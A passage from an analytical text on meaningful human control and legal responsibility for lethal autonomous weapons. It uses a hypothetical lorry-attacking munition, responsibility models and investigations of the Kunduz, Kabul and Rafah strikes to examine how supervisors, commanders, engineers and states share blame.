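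If supervisors accepted false matches as often as the public accepted wrong advice, they would still prevent many deaths. In the earlier example, an eight-hour search had a 38% chance of at least one wrongful attack. A supervisor who let through 18% of the false matches would reduce this to about 8%, while one who let through half would reduce it only to 21%.

The real figure could easily be closer to half, because the experiment was easier for participants than a night shift would be. They formed their own opinion before hearing the AI's, and about half the advice was wrong, which gave them reason to stay alert. The supervisor on the road, however, sees the match before forming an opinion and has usually found the software to be right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently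 accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiment also did not measure how often people fail to act when nothing prompts them, which is the main danger when a supervisor has only a general power to abort.

### The ResQu model

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate how much a supervisor contributes to the outcome if they nearly always agree with the machine. The method uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability that X takes the value x. Entropy is zero if the result is certain and one bit for a fair coin toss.

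Their formula for the human share is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken, such as attacking a lorry or leaving it alone. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's sensor readings, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given". The top line is the uncertainty that remains about the action once all the Y values are known, and the bottom line is the total uncertainty about the action. The human share is 0 if the machine's output determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of the machine.

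When a person makes the final decision on a weapon's use, this reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X), where X is that decision and Y is the machine's classification of the object.

Suppose that the software marks 100 out of every 1,000 lorries as military, and 98 of them really are. The supervisor approves 98 attacks and refuses two, but cannot order an attack on an unmarked lorry. The calculation has three steps:

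1. The supervisor attacks 98 lorries in 1,000, so H(X) = −0.098 log₂ 0.098 − 0.902 log₂ 0.902 ≈ 0.463 bits.
2. For the 900 unmarked lorries, no uncertainty remains. For the 100 marked ones, the chance of refusal is 2%, which gives an entropy of 0.141 bits. Weighted by how common each group is, H(X | Y) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.141 ≈ 0.014 bits.
3. The human share is 0.014 / 0.463, or about 3%.

This result does not depend on which two lorries the supervisor refused, because the formula measures how far a person's decisions depart from the machine's output, not whether those departures do any good. If the supervisor refused the two civilian lorries, they prevented every wrongful attack and still have a share of 3%. A supervisor who tossed a coin for each marked lorry would have a share of about 35%.

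With this qualification, the model helps show when a supervisor is likely to matter. Douer and Meyer applied it to a weapon whose operator is rational, knows how good the machine is and has separate information about the target. The human share depended mainly on sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from things that resemble them. In their example, the share was below 20% when the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the person, and close to zero when it was more than three times as sensitive. When the two were equally sensitive, the share was between 40% and 60% if both were good at the task and between 60% and 80% if both were poor.

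The share was higher if the person and the machine had very different standards for attacking. With a machine three times as sensitive, the share rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when one side's threshold of evidence was more than ten times the other's. A supervisor who gives much more weight to a civilian driver's life than the engineers did would therefore rely less on the software. Giving supervisors information that the software lacks, such as video from a second drone, can also increase their contribution.

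Approval and veto can produce the same share in the model because the person makes the final decision in both. But the model leaves out time, which is the main practical difference between them. It also assumes that the human and the machine behave consistently, although a supervisor may become less attentive over a long shift.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the same researchers tested the model in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with automated help. The model's predictions correlated strongly with what participants did and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was that people who were bad at the task relied too little on a system much better than they were.

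The measure is still an average over many decisions, which limits its use in a trial about one death. Douer and Meyer contrast it with Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's model for assigning responsibility for a particular past event. In that model, a person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made the difference. If the munition needed the supervisor's approval to hit the flour lorry, N is zero and the supervisor's responsibility is 1, even if their average share is 3%. A court's approach would be closer to Chockler and Halpern's, because it has to consider what the supervisor did about this lorry.

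A low share does not in itself excuse a person, because someone who approves every match without looking has a share of zero, and that may be entirely their own fault.

### The moral crumple zone

A supervisor with little real influence may still take most of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the same way, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

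Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in a key tank, and managers had put up with a recurring fault in the pipes. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that public attention focused on them and largely overlooked the people who had created the conditions in which they worked.

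The second Patriot shootdown seems to fit her description. An army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, in its view, there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and attributed the board's reasoning to hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do. The director gave the order that led to the launch and had some power to stop the missile. But other people had left the batteries in automatic mode and designed a system in which an order to prepare could cause a launch.

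A supervisor who made an honest mistake about the flour lorry would normally not be convicted of a war crime. The supervisor is at greater risk of a reprimand, dismissal or court martial for negligence, because an army may prefer to settle the matter quickly rather than hold a long inquiry into its own procurement.

Elish's idea should not excuse every operator of a complex machine, because supervisors would then have little reason to pay attention. A fair test is whether a trained and attentive person, with the same screen and the same time, would probably have recognised the flour lorry and stopped the attack. If so, it is reasonable to blame a supervisor who did not. Otherwise, investigators should look at the people who designed the task and how to divide responsibility among them.

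### Varying supervision by weapon and setting

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of technology Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that different weapons need different forms of supervision. They give the human three roles. A "fail-safe actor" prevents unlawful harm when the weapon goes wrong, an "accountability attractor" is someone the law can hold responsible, and a "moral agency enactor" ensures that a person makes decisions about people's lives. A human with only the second role could become the moral crumple zone that Elish describes, held accountable for harm they could not prevent.

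Their earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, tries to give the supervisor real control by requiring training in the weapon's limits and a design that lets people understand what the machine is doing and why. It also adapts a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

- **L1:** a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **L2:** software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
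- **L3:** software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
- **L4:** software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
- **L5:** software selects and attacks without further human involvement after activation.

The default is L1 or L2, and states could allow less control only through agreed exceptions. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest L3 for targets planners have already identified, or for places a person has confirmed are free of civilians. L4 might be acceptable for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as the Phalanx. They consider L5 incompatible with meaningful human control. Features that make a weapon less predictable, including loitering, learned decision-making and swarming, are reasons to apply the stricter levels.

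The lorry munition loiters over a road that civilians use, so the default would apply. Even approval of each attack would not be enough, because at L3 the software presents one lorry and the supervisor only has to say yes. At L2 the supervisor must compare several lorries, which may make it harder to agree out of habit. If the enemy jams the link, the munition cannot attack. That is probably the right result on this road, since nobody could check whether the next lorry is civilian, though armies will object.

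The exception for defensive weapons is less convincing. A Patriot battery protecting an airfield defends an occupied site, so the proposal might allow L4, roughly the level of control under which the Tornado's crew died. The automatic mode was so dangerous because the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Amoroso and Tamburrini want their rules to take account of where a weapon operates as well as what it is for, but their suggested exception mentions only the purpose. It would be safer to allow L4 only where there is little civilian or friendly traffic, or where the attack is too heavy for people to approve each shot.

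The stricter rule for swarms would also limit how many munitions an army can use at once. If choosing among several lorries takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, the forty munitions in the earlier example need 74 minutes of attention every hour. One person cannot provide that, so the army must either assign more supervisors or launch fewer munitions.

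## What the people in control can know about time, surroundings and objectives

People can control the munition only as well as they understand what it will encounter. The engineer who writes the target profile needs to know what the local civilian lorries look like, the commander needs to know when those lorries use the road, and the supervisor needs to know what the lorry on the screen is carrying.

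*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) lists accurate information as one of four conditions for human control. The others are that the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, that a person acts and can intervene in time, and that somebody is accountable to a certain standard. Heather Roff, who studies international politics and military technology, and Richard Moyes, who runs the British disarmament organisation Article 36, wrote the paper for diplomats at a CCW meeting in Geneva.

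The people in control need information about the outcomes they want and those they want to avoid, how the technology works, and the context in which it will operate. Roff and Moyes think of a technology as a tool that turns a user's intention into an outcome in a particular setting, so a gap in any of these three areas weakens control. For example, a commander may understand how a munition works and have a good reason to stop ammunition being moved along a road, but still cannot predict what the munition will hit without knowing who else uses the road.

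The user must also start the weapon while the information about its context "is still relevant". Most of that information comes from other people and machines. The commander therefore has to judge how close the source was to the road, how reliable it has been and whether anyone can check it.

A demand for accurate information, taken literally, would rule out most weapons, since artillery officers also fire at places they cannot see. Roff and Moyes ask for "sufficient" confidence and accept that states will have to decide politically how much that is. More usefully, they claim that a commander becomes less able to predict outcomes as the weapon becomes less predictable, the environment more complex, the area wider and the operation longer. An autonomous weapon can add to all four problems at once.

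### An assessment that expires

The commander knows when the munition launches but not when it will strike. The interval is usually a few minutes for a guided missile but can last up to two and a half hours for a munition like the Harpy.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares the problem to archery. A skilled archer senses the wind and shoots during a lull, but the wind can still change while the arrow is in the air. The longer the flight, the less the archer's skill at release determines where the arrow lands.

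Suppose that at 5:00 am a scout correctly reports that only the army is using the road. At 5:40, shelling in a nearby town sends families onto it in their lorries. The commander's assessment was sound when they made it, and the munition is working as designed, but the assessment is now out of date. If the traffic has a 10% chance of changing in any hour, the commander can be 95% sure that the scout's report still holds after half an hour, but only 43% sure after eight hours.

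The ICRC's approach requires the user to allow, at activation, for "all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances" before a strike. A weekly market that opens at nine is foreseeable, and so is the effect of shelling that a neighbouring unit has already planned, if someone tells the commander about it. People suddenly fleeing a chemical leak is probably not a foreseeable change.

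Lawyers have not settled how long an assessment lasts. Sari points to a 2021 SIPRI report that left several questions open, including how far ahead an attacker may make the assessment, how long it stays valid after activation and whether anyone must keep it current. He also argues that an attacker must verify the target before weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, because the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives. An attacker who cannot finish verifying the target at launch therefore cannot finish the proportionality assessment then.

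The ICRC expects lawfulness to be assessed at launch, but it also says that attackers must keep collecting information during an attack as far as feasible, and that instructions issued beforehand are not enough precaution on their own. So on either view, a commander with a working radio link should keep asking for updates on the road. The disagreement matters more when nobody can recall the munition, because then only the machine can make the checks that Sari thinks must follow the launch.

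Commanders could reduce the difficulty by limiting the search to the period when their information is reliable, rather than to how long the munition's fuel lasts. If a scout's report is reliable until six, the search would end at six, and commanders could start another once they had a new report.

### Surroundings that change or deceive

In June 2026, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a set of fictional scenarios about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The scenarios show how much a commander may have to find out. Most of the land scenarios take place in a war between two states, Alpha and Beta.

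One closely resembles the lorry case. A Beta supply convoy drives through a narrow corridor in poor light, sometimes merging with civilian traffic, and Alpha plans to attack it near a canal bridge. Alpha's sensors keep losing the convoy behind terrain and civilian vehicles. Forecasters expect more cloud within the hour. Alpha believes that one vehicle carries specialised munitions or air-defence parts but has not established which.

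Persi Paoli and colleagues then vary seven conditions, including the quality of the intelligence, the weather and electronic interference. Each has a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. In the adverse version, the military lorries resemble commercial ones, civilian vehicles drive inside the convoy, and interference makes the same vehicle appear on the screen more than once. In the uncertain version, civilian traffic fluctuates unpredictably, and signals suggest a military load without proving it.

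The decision may be harder for a commander who does not know whether the road is full of civilians than for one who knows it is and so has a clear reason to call off the attack. The uncertain commander must decide how much doubt to accept. Waiting for a better view could improve the commander's information but increase the danger to civilians, because the convoy may soon disperse into a more populated part of the corridor.

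UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) presents its scenarios as a reference tool for governments still working out their positions. By design, it gives no legal conclusions. A commander can learn from its questions what to ask before launching, but not how good the answers must be.

Weather and time of day affect the munition as well as the traffic. The ICRC says that users must understand how the munition's sensors perform at night, in bad weather and under enemy interference, just as someone who drops a satellite-guided bomb must know that the enemy can send false navigation signals. The munition requires more of its user than the bomb does because poor sensor conditions can change which objects it treats as targets, while false signals change where a bomb falls.

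Software that has learned from examples is especially vulnerable to unfamiliar conditions. Suppose the engineers trained the munition on pictures of lorries on dry summer roads, and the army uses it in January. Snow hides the edges of the cargo beds, and drivers have covered their radiators against the cold. The 1% error rate came from summer tests and is of little use for predicting errors in these conditions. The matching score may also stay high, giving no warning of the problem. A score of 0.95 means that the software finds a strong resemblance to its military examples, and it can find one in a picture unlike anything in its training data.

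UNIDIR (2021) summarises an earlier report that describes the results of such data problems as "known unknown" failures. An army can know that these failures will happen but not when or in what form. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether a weapon can detect that its performance is getting worse, and what it will do then. Engineers could make the munition stop searching when the contrast in its pictures falls too low. That would help in fog but might not in snow, where the pictures can be sharp.

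The enemy may also plant false information. Devitt, who works on military autonomy in Australia, describes a soldier in a tank who is about to fire at a building. A normally reliable data feed shows civilians in front of it, so the soldier holds fire. The enemy has planted a false picture in the feed, but by coincidence there really are civilians outside. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, because the soldier's belief is well supported but true only by luck.

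Devitt discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's remedy, which is to ask whether the person would have believed something different if the facts had been different. The soldier would have believed the same thing even if nobody had been outside, because the planted picture would have looked the same.

Under Nozick's test, a person knows something only if they would not believe it were it false. Suppose a display reads "no civilian vehicles detected" both when the road is empty and when fog has blinded the camera. A commander who trusts it will be right on a clear morning, but on a foggy one that trust leads to the death of a driver the camera could not see. The law does not require knowledge in this sense, and a reasonable belief is normally enough. But a designer or tester who applied Nozick's test would find the fault in the display before an attack depended on it.

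### What a target profile leaves out

A target profile uses features such as length, wheel spacing and engine heat as a proxy for a legal category that sensors cannot measure. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The features in a profile are at best evidence of the first condition and are no evidence of the second.

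A lorry can match the target profile and still be protected from attack. Armies often build ambulances on the same chassis as their cargo lorries, and a red cross painted on the side may be invisible to an infrared camera overhead. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether the software has learned the emblem that local medical units use, since some use a red crescent. Another lorry may have stopped because its crew want to surrender. A person watching might notice a white cloth at the window, but a profile based on shape and heat would not include it.

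The military value of a target can also change while the munition is searching. Suppose the commander wants to keep ammunition from reaching a battle, and the enemy withdraws at noon. An army lorry on the road at three o'clock may still be a military objective, but destroying it achieves less, so the law would permit less harm to civilians nearby. The munition would still compare the lorry with the same profile and threshold that it used in the morning. The ICRC similarly observes that destroying identical objects can bring different advantages as the wider situation develops.

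Even without such changes, the profile may not match what the commander intended. The commander wants to stop loaded ammunition lorries on their way to the front, but the profile covers military lorries, including empty ones driving back and one that carries a field kitchen. Attacking those may be lawful, but it uses up munitions and exposes civilians to risk for little benefit.

Vague instructions create a similar gap. In another of UNIDIR's scenarios, Alpha has to secure a road that civilians are still using, and its forces may attack only enemy troops who pose an "immediate threat" to the route. The scenario raises the questions of how to define that phrase and whether the machine would have to measure it. An engineer might translate it as "armed people within 200 metres of the road", and the officer who wrote "immediate threat" might never see that rule. It would cover soldiers preparing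 an ambush, but also soldiers running away and perhaps a farmer with a hunting rifle.

Secrecy can hide the objective from the person operating the weapon. Suppose an informant has told military planners about a shipment of missiles. To protect the informant, the planners give the operator only a target profile, a boundary and a deadline. The operator can see families arriving on the road but cannot tell whether the shipment has already passed, and so cannot judge whether further strikes are worth the risk. The planners, who know the purpose, may not see the families. They could still give the operator a usable instruction without revealing the source, such as a coded message that ends the mission once the shipment has passed.

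Roff and Moyes note that military classification and commercial confidentiality limit public discussion of how these weapons work. The same restrictions can keep information from users. If the manufacturer will not describe its training data, the commander cannot find out whether the software was trained on images of lorries in snow.

### One wrong figure in the lorry case

Suppose the road in the earlier calculation carries 30 civilian lorries an hour instead of six because a bridge on another route has closed. With the same 1% error rate, the average number of wrongful attacks in half an hour rises from 0.03 to 30 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.15, and the chance of at least one rises from 3% to 14%. Over eight hours, that chance rises from 38% to 91%.

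The last column of the table assumes that two military lorries also pass each hour and that the munition still attacks nine out of ten of them.

| Conditions | Half an hour | Eight hours | Share of attacks that hit civilian lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six civilian lorries an hour, 1% error | 3% | 38% | 3% |
| 30 civilian lorries an hour, 1% error | 14% | 91% | 14% |
| Six civilian lorries an hour, 5% error | 14% | 91% | 14% |
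| 30 civilian lorries an hour, 5% error | 53% | More than 99% | 45% |

The second and third rows are the same because the formula multiplies traffic by error. Snow that raises the error rate to 5% is as dangerous as five times the traffic. A wrong traffic estimate is easier to discover than a wrong error rate, because anyone with a view of the road can count lorries, but measuring the error rate in snow requires a test with lorries whose status the testers already know.

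In the last row, the commander is wrong about both figures. Nearly half of the attacks would hit civilian lorries, although the commander expected about one in 31.

A sensible commander would also allow for doubt about the estimate. Suppose the staff think there is an 80% chance that traffic is six lorries an hour and a 20% chance that the bridge has closed and traffic is 30 lorries an hour. The risk for half an hour is then 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 14%, or about 5%, and for eight hours it is about 49%. A commander who uses only the most likely traffic figure will leave out the possibility that would do the most damage, and will report risks of 3% and 38%.

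### When a mistake excuses the commander

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility "only if it negates the mental element required by the crime". If the commander honestly believed that six civilian lorries an hour used the road, the ICC must judge their intent and knowledge on that basis. They knowingly accepted a 3% risk over half an hour, although the risk they imposed was 14%.

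The text does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so even a careless commander can rely on a mistake. Judges are less likely, though, to believe that someone honestly held an absurd belief. Many national legal systems excuse a mistake only if it was also reasonable, at least for some offences. In *Galić*, the ICTY considered what a reasonable person would have believed or expected, which is also less favourable to a commander who ignored obvious signs.

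A rule from the trials after the Second World War protects commanders from being judged in hindsight. In late 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating from Finland through northern Norway. He expected Soviet troops to pursue him, so he ordered his soldiers to evacuate the population of Finnmark and destroy the housing and other property there. The pursuit never came. In 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge, although it convicted him of other crimes. The judges asked whether he had "acted within the limits of honest judgment" given the conditions as they appeared to him then, not whether the destruction had been necessary.

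Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, and they now generally add that the judgement must be reasonable. It seems fair to a commander who launched on a good report that later proved false. If the bridge closed ten minutes after the launch and nobody could have predicted it, the commander and the state may not have broken the law, and the driver's death may legally be an accident.

The rule protects people who use the information they have, but IHL also requires them to look for more. The ICRC describes a duty to do everything feasible to obtain information that allows a meaningful assessment of the consequences, drawing on all sources reasonably available at the time. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Spending ten minutes counting lorries is probably feasible if another drone can fly along the road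 first, but it may not be if the ammunition will reach the front in five minutes.

The result therefore depends on why the commander was wrong. Suppose a patrol reported the closed bridge an hour before the launch, but nobody at headquarters had read the message. Article 32 protects the commander, but the state may still be responsible, as in the earlier example of staff who never passed on the traffic times. If the commander read the message and still entered six lorries an hour, there was no mistake of fact. A 91% risk over eight hours might still fall short of practical certainty under Article 30, but a court that accepts recklessness as sufficient would have strong evidence of it.

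The harder case is a commander who suspected that the traffic had changed and avoided asking. Some legal systems treat deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires awareness and does not mention deliberate ignorance, so it is uncertain how far the ICC would do the same. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander was already practically certain of the change and avoided confirming it, which is difficult if the commander told no one of the suspicion.

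An autonomous weapon also makes it less clear which moment the Rendulic rule covers. Rendulic's soldiers carried out his order under his command, so he could have changed it as reports came in. The commander on the road may have no such chance after launch. If a court looks only at what they knew at launch, almost any change during an eight-hour search could excuse them. The court should also ask whether it was reasonable to launch a weapon that nobody could recall, for that long, on information likely to go out of date. The court can then take the length of the search into account without blaming the commander for events that nobody could foresee.

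### Kunduz, Kabul and Rafah

Wrong information also leads to unlawful or mistaken attacks when people choose every target themselves. Three investigations show how armed forces have treated those responsible.

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a building the Taliban had seized. According to the US military's investigation, published in April 2016, they had taken off early without a full briefing, and a communications failure kept them from receiving updates. After the aircraft moved away to avoid a missile threat, its sensors pointed to an open field instead of the target. The crew searched for a building that matched the description they had been given and settled on the hospital.

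The military already had the hospital's coordinates. Médecins Sans Frontières had sent them, and they were on the list of places that forces must not strike. About a minute before firing, the crew sent their headquarters the location they were about to attack, but nobody there matched it to the list in time. The charity reached the military by telephone during the attack, but the firing continued for many more minutes.

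The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. They found no war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative or disciplinary measures, such as reprimands and removal from command, but none faced criminal charges. Their reasoning about intent would fit Article 30 better than *Galić*, under which the investigators would also have had to consider recklessness.

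In Kabul on 29 August 2021, American forces had far more time to look. They watched a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing to bomb the airport, then destroyed it with a drone missile. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The observers had probably mistaken water containers for explosives.

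The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the strike to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The video showed a child near the target about two minutes before the launch, though he said the child was easy to miss. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that nobody would be punished.

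On 23 March 2025, Israeli soldiers near Rafah, in southern Gaza, fired on ambulances, a fire engine and later a United Nations vehicle, killing 15 medics and aid workers. An Israeli military inquiry concluded the following month that most of the firing resulted from a misunderstanding. It said an officer did not recognise the ambulances because of poor visibility at night and believed the troops faced a threat. Video from a dead medic's phone showed the vehicles with their emergency lights flashing. The army dismissed a deputy battalion commander, partly for giving an incomplete and inaccurate report, and reprimanded a brigade commander. The Palestine Red Crescent, which lost eight medics, rejected the inquiry's findings.

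None of these attacks involved a weapon that chose its own target, and investigators could identify the people who had decided to fire. Even so, the announced sanctions were administrative at most. The existing law on mistakes already produces cases in which a civilian dies and nobody goes to prison, so autonomy cannot be blamed for all of them.

Autonomy could still make it more common. Investigators at Kunduz could ask the crew what they had been told, what they saw and why they thought the hospital was the target. After the strike on the flour lorry, investigators could ask the commander about the traffic estimate, but nobody could explain why that lorry seemed military, because nobody had formed a belief about it.

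### Whether sensors and logs give commanders better information

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that these problems existed before the weapons did, and that better sensors may reduce them. Devitt imagines a child who walks into a building after someone has fired at it. For most of history nobody could do anything at that point, but a weapon that detected the child could abort or change course. Devitt also suggests that machines may eventually assess some aspects of a target faster and more thoroughly than people, and regards this "timely knowledge advantage" as a reason to consider their use ethically justified.

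The comparison with artillery supports this reply, because the munition examines the lorry seconds before it strikes, while a shell fired at the road lands regardless of what is there. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask users to compare an autonomous weapon with a non-autonomous one intended to have the same effect. The munition may compare well with an unguided shell, but it may not compare well with a remotely piloted drone that has good video and an attentive operator.

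The munition's sensors could also detect when the commander's assumptions have failed. They should count an average of one civilian lorry every ten minutes if traffic is six an hour, and five if it is 30 an hour. Suppose the engineers program the munition to stop attacking and report back if it counts four or more in any ten-minute period. Under the Poisson model, a single period would trigger this rule 73% of the time if traffic had risen to 30 an hour, but only 2% of the time if it was still six. At 30 an hour, the chance of triggering the rule at least once in two successive periods would be about 93%.

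That improves on a time limit alone, because the search ends when the information stops being true, not when the commander guessed that it might. It works for anything that the munition can count, but it would not reveal that the army had returned a requisitioned lorry to its owner, or that the battle had ended. Sari expects autonomous weapons to have far less onboard processing capacity than a headquarters for the foreseeable future, so some relevant information will be available at headquarters but not to the weapon.

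More information does not guarantee better judgement. The observers in Kabul had hours of video but misinterpreted it. At Kunduz, a single line from a list would have been enough, but it did not reach the people who needed it. A munition that sends its commander continuous video could cause both failures, because the commander may have too much to watch and still not receive the one message that matters. Automation bias adds to the danger if the software has already labelled the lorry.

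Logs are perhaps more promising than live video. After fifty flights, the staff could know how many civilian lorries use the road at each hour, how this varies with the weather and how often the munition has been wrong. A commander planning the next flight would then have a better estimate than an artillery officer could usually get. Someone would still need to check which of the destroyed lorries had been military, because if the munition records every match as a success, its log will contain no errors even when it has hit civilian lorries.

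Such records also raise the legal standard. As more information becomes reasonably available, fewer mistakes are reasonable, and a state that ignores its own logs will struggle to show that it took all feasible precautions. But Article 32 still protects an accused person who never saw them. An army worried about prosecutions might therefore prefer that its commanders see less, even though the driver needs them to see more. Requiring commanders to review and sign for the latest log before each launch would remove much of that incentive. If the first munition had counted fifteen civilian lorries in half an hour, a commander who signed for that log and launched the next munition on the old estimate of six an hour could no longer claim to have believed that estimate.

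## Assigning responsibility when several people share control

The argument for basing legal accountability on human control has four steps:

1. To be responsible for an unlawful strike, a person needs enough control over it and enough knowledge of what might happen.
2. Design and review, operating limits, and supervision each give someone part of that control and knowledge.
3. Together, the people involved determine what the weapon can attack, where and when it searches, and whether anyone stops it.
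4. So for every unlawful strike, somebody is responsible.

The first three steps are plausible, except in rare cases such as a fault that no test could find. But the conclusion does not follow, because a group can together have enough control and knowledge for responsibility even if no single member does. The engineers know how the munition makes mistakes but not where the army will send it. The commander knows the road but may know little about the software. The supervisor sees the lorry but may have only seconds to act.

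The danger a munition poses on a road depends on both its error rate and the traffic. If only the engineers know the error rate and only the commander knows the traffic, neither can work out the danger.

Delay also makes responsibility harder to assign. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that autonomous cyber weapons may act long after someone has authorised them, which lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system then did.

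### One strike traced through four people

Suppose nearly all the army lorries in the munition's training pictures had canvas covers, so the software learned to treat a cover as a sign of a military lorry. In tests, it misidentified 20% of civilian lorries with covers but only 0.5% of those without. Because one in 40 of the civilian test lorries had a cover, the average error rate was still about 1%. The engineers put all three error rates in an annex to the test report for the defence ministry, but only the average in the manual.

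Six canvas-covered civilian lorries, all from a flour mill, pass along the road each hour. The commander sets a half-hour limit and expects a 3% chance of at least one wrongful attack. With a 20% error rate, the average number of wrongful attacks is 6 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.6, so the actual chance of at least one is 45%.

The munition selects a flour lorry. The supervisor is busy with another munition's alert, so the veto arrives one second too late, as in the earlier example with a 20-second window.

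| Person | What they controlled | What they knew | Possible charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Training pictures, target profile, threshold and manual | Canvas covers cause errors, but not which road the army would choose | No war crime; perhaps negligence under national law, for leaving the 20% figure out of the manual |
| Legal reviewer | Whether to approve the munition, and on what conditions | The 1% average, but not the annex, which they never opened | No war crime; perhaps a disciplinary offence for a careless review |
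| Commander | Road, hour, time limit and number of munitions | Six lorries with covers pass each hour, but not that covers matter | Not a war crime under Article 30, and probably not under *Galić*, because the risk seemed to be 3% |
| Supervisor | A veto lasting 20 seconds | What the lorry looked like, but not why the software had chosen it | Probably none, because they tried to stop the attack |

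None of the four people in the table knew both that covers cause errors and that the flour lorries had covers. But the ministry had the annex and the army unit knew the traffic, so the state had both facts. If officials could feasibly have passed the warning on, a claim that the state failed to take precautions would be much stronger than a case against any of the four.

Dan Kuwali's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* sets out a "chain of responsibility" for such cases. Manufacturers would be responsible for defects, negligence and inadequate safeguards, and programmers for intentionally designing software that foreseeably breaks IHL. Commanders and operators would be responsible for authorising a weapon without appropriate control or supervision, and the state for failing to regulate, review or supervise. An investigator can use this list to identify whom to examine, but each party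 is responsible only if at fault. In this case, the programmers intended no violation, and the commander set a short limit and arranged supervision. The remaining grounds are possible negligence by the manufacturer and a poor review by the state.

If the manual had included one sentence warning that the munition often attacks civilian lorries with canvas covers, the commander would have known the relevant facts about both the weapon and its surroundings. Launching anyway would have meant accepting a 45% risk, which a court that followed *Galić* could well call reckless. Several proposals therefore try to ensure that one person has both kinds of knowledge. Others accept that knowledge will stay divided and change what each person is responsible for.

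### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws its account of control from the debate on free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to decisions that people carry out through machines, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

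Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. One example of failure is software that seems to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies but actually detects the snow behind the wolves, so it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. The munition makes the same kind of mistake. The commander's reason for attacking a lorry is that it carries ammunition, but the software responds to the lorry's canvas cover.

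Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position both to understand its capabilities and possible effects and to recognise that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They conclude that there is "arguably a responsibility gap", because nobody meets both parts of the condition. The engineers and the commander in the lorry case are in almost the same position.

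Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that users must check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make such checks unduly difficult. But a commander who has never heard of the problem with covers is unlikely to ask about it. The legal scholar Mark Roorda has argued that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough to keep control and prevent a gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do all that these procedures would demand. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former ICTY prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before each use, including the weapon's accuracy, the enemy's ability to tamper with its software and the training of its operators.

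An army cannot satisfy the tracing condition just by naming someone as responsible. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the person must have suitable training and a practical ability to act on the responsibility. Kozlovski also finds a problem with the tracking condition, because the relevant reasons may not favour any single action. For example, reasonable commanders could disagree about whether a threshold of 0.90 or 0.95 in the earlier table is better, so it is unclear which setting would track their reasons.

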